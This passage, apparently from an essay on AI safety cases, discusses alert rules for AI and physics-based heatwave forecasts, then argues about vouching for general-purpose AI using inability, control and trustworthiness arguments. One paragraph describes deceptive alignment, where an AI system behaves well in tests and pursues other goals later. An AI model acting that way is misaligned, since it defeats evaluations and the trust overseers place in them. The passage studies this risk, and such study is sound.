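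The city is invented, but the situation is realistic. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) reports that a heatwave in late June broke all-time temperature records in several central and northern European countries.

The two levels need very different assumptions. Suppose the temperature reaches 40 °C but every member of the AI ensemble is 2 or 3 degrees too low. The ordinary warning still goes out, because 37 °C is well above 34 °C. The emergency alert doesn't, because no member reaches 39 °C. The ordinary warning therefore needs only the weak assumption that errors on record days won't be enormous. The emergency alert needs a safety case of its own:

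| Part | Emergency alerts, three days ahead |
|---|---|
| Claim | WeatherNext 2's probabilities of reaching 39 °C are accurate enough for deciding on alerts, unless the trigger below applies |
| Scored evidence | At 5,778 weather stations in 2022, its Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours |
| Assumptions | The city is like those stations, coming summers will be like 2022, and the current version is as good as the one tested |
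| Trigger | A member of either ensemble exceeds 40 °C, the soil is drier than in any scored summer, or the developers have changed the model since the test |
| Fallback | The alert goes out if the IFS ensemble gives at least a 10% chance of 39 °C, whatever the AI ensemble gives |
| Later check | The service compares both ensembles with station readings for every summer day, with or without an alert |

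The 40 °C limit is based on the assumption that scored cases become too rare to be useful about 2 degrees above a station's old record. The soil condition is included because dry soil can intensify a heatwave, and an AI model may not take soil moisture as an input.

Suppose each ensemble has 50 members. Three members of the AI ensemble reach 39 °C, a chance of 6%, and none exceeds 40 °C. Nine members of the IFS ensemble reach 39 °C, a chance of 18%, and two of them exceed 40 °C. Those two members activate the fallback, and the alert goes out. The AI ensemble alone would have triggered neither the fallback nor the alert. If a model tends to forecast too little heat beyond the old record, its own forecasts are a poor way to detect such heat in advance.

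The alert could still be a mistake. When scored against ERA5, the IFS ensemble forecast heat far beyond the old record more than eight times as often as it occurred. If it overestimated by as much here, the true chance would be about 2%, too low by the city's own reasoning to justify the alert. The fallback therefore also depends on the unscored claim that well-tested physical equations make the IFS ensemble more trustworthy in unprecedented heat. The city should list this claim among its assumptions.

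The temperature trigger may also be incomplete. *Prediction of Hot and cold extremes* (Magnusson, 2026) lists duration and geographical extent, as well as temperature, among the ways to define an extreme event. A heatwave could last longer than any before it without exceeding 38 °C, and the trigger would miss it.

Before the later check, the service should decide what result would make it withdraw a claim. For example, it might claim that its ordinary warnings precede at least 80% of hot spells. If the true rate is exactly 80% and the hot spells are independent, there is about a 20% chance that it will miss six or more out of 20, but only about a 3% chance that it will miss eight or more. Eight misses would therefore be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the claim. The city has no past cases for emergency alerts, so it would have to combine its results with those of other cities, counting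 a heatwave that hits several of them as little more than one case.

### AI and physics-based forecasts side by side

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its physics-based IFS ensemble. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS ENS consists of 51 forecasts, runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km instead of 9 km, and ECMWF calls the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and other parts of the Earth system. ECMWF writes in *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it aims to combine the strengths of the two approaches, not to replace physics-based modelling.

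Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI systems' errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller for forecasts several days ahead. Like other AI models, AIFS locates tropical cyclones well but makes them too weak. Similarly, according to a set of ECMWF slides, the AI systems capture extremes in general but get the magnitude of some types wrong.

ECMWF publishes both the IFS and AIFS ensemble forecasts and leaves users to decide which suits their needs. A warning service therefore needs its own rule for when they disagree. It also can't treat them as independent. ECMWF says the second version of AIFS ENS, which went live on 12 May 2026, takes its starting state from the IFS. If that starting state misses a developing heatwave, both ensembles may miss it.

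Frequent upgrades also limit the evidence available for each version. ECMWF (2026) planned a third version of AIFS for the last quarter of 2026, and expects that IFS upgrades will usually require AIFS upgrades because they change the starting states. At this pace, a version may be in use for only one European summer, which is too short to collect many independent cases of record heat. ECMWF can run a new version on past summers, but the results are weaker evidence if the version was trained on those summers. A service can keep using old scores only if it assumes that the new version is at least as good at forecasting record heat. It could test that assumption by running the new version in the background for a while, without acting on its forecasts. Hawkins and colleagues recommend this approach, called shadow deployment, as one way to test a component under real conditions.

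### Vouching for systems more capable than people

AlphaFold and AI weather models also seem to support a much broader inference, that people can vouch for a system more capable than themselves if they can check its outputs. Nobody can work out a protein's structure from its sequence as well as AlphaFold does, but the CASP assessors could tell that its predictions were right by comparing them with experimental structures. If checking an answer is easier than producing one, perhaps people could one day vouch in the same way for AI systems that are better than them at almost everything.

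This inference is partly sound, because the CASP results do show that people can establish how accurate a system is without matching its abilities or understanding how it works. But the results established AlphaFold's accuracy only on stable proteins, most of which had many known relatives. They did not reveal that it would usually miss a protein's second fold. The assurance is justified only because use is limited to the kinds of protein tested, and without that limit the good scores would have misled people.

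Checking every output doesn't solve this problem. Mathematicians who accept an AI-written proof because Lean has checked it are vouching only for that proof. They can't infer from the check whether the same AI gives sound medical advice.

AlphaFold and weather models are also limited in what they can output. AlphaFold produces a structure whatever its input, so the worst it can do directly is produce a wrong one. A weather model only produces forecasts and can't order an evacuation. A general-purpose AI system may summarise a report for one user and run code for the next, with access to a company's accounts. Its developers can't list all the ways it might cause harm, let alone score it on each.

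ISO's (2023) standard for describing operational design domains gives an unlimited domain to driverless cars at level 5, the highest level of automation, because they are supposed to drive everywhere. Such a car has no boundary to detect and no point at which a fallback has to take over, so the evidence for its safety has to cover every condition it might meet. The same is true of a general-purpose AI system that people can use for anything.

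Tests of a general-purpose system may also be less representative of real use. A weather model gets the same kind of input in a test as in operation, so there is no reason to expect it to behave differently. But researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during tests and pursues other goals later. Feakins and colleagues use it as one of two hazards in a sample safety case. If a system can recognise tests, even a very long record of good test outputs may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

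Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases that rely mainly on tests of the finished system. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test aircraft don't crash. They want safety cases for AI to start at the beginning of development and continue until the system is retired. The FourCastNet experiment supports their view, because ordinary scores didn't reveal the problem with the version trained without strong tropical cyclones, but anyone who knew those storms were missing from the training data would have had good reason to worry. General-purpose systems, though, have such vast training data that gaps are harder to identify, and their developers have less established theory to guide their decisions than aircraft engineers do.

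### Narrow claims for general-purpose systems

Developers can reply that a safety case doesn't have to cover everything a system could do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a type of claim that holds only within defined operating boundaries. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to sort customers' emails into six categories, and ordinary software rejects any output other than the six labels. The company can score the model on 5,000 of its own emails, limit the claim to emails in English, and send emails in other languages to staff. The model may be able to write malware, but that hardly matters in this use, where the model is about as easy to bound as AlphaFold.

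This reply is right, but something other than the model's good behaviour has to enforce the boundary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument that help show why. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm in question. It assumes that users won't get more out of the system than the testers did, which may stop being true when someone finds a better way of prompting it. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it, as the software that rejects unexpected outputs does for the emails. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't.

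Using checked outputs to justify confidence in a more capable system is a trustworthiness argument. It needs a much stronger transfer assumption than the argument for the email sorter does, because no outside barrier limits the damage if the system behaves differently in an unfamiliar case.

Narrow claims also don't add up to a general one, because they cover only the uses someone has listed, and much of the appeal of a general-purpose system is that people can use it for others. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case into separate parts, because the parts of a complex system affect each other. If the company later lets a second AI system issue refunds based on the email labels, a wrong label can cost money. The sorter's score on 5,000 emails would still be correct, but the company would need a new argument that this error rate is acceptable, and new evidence about customers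 who word their emails to get a refund.
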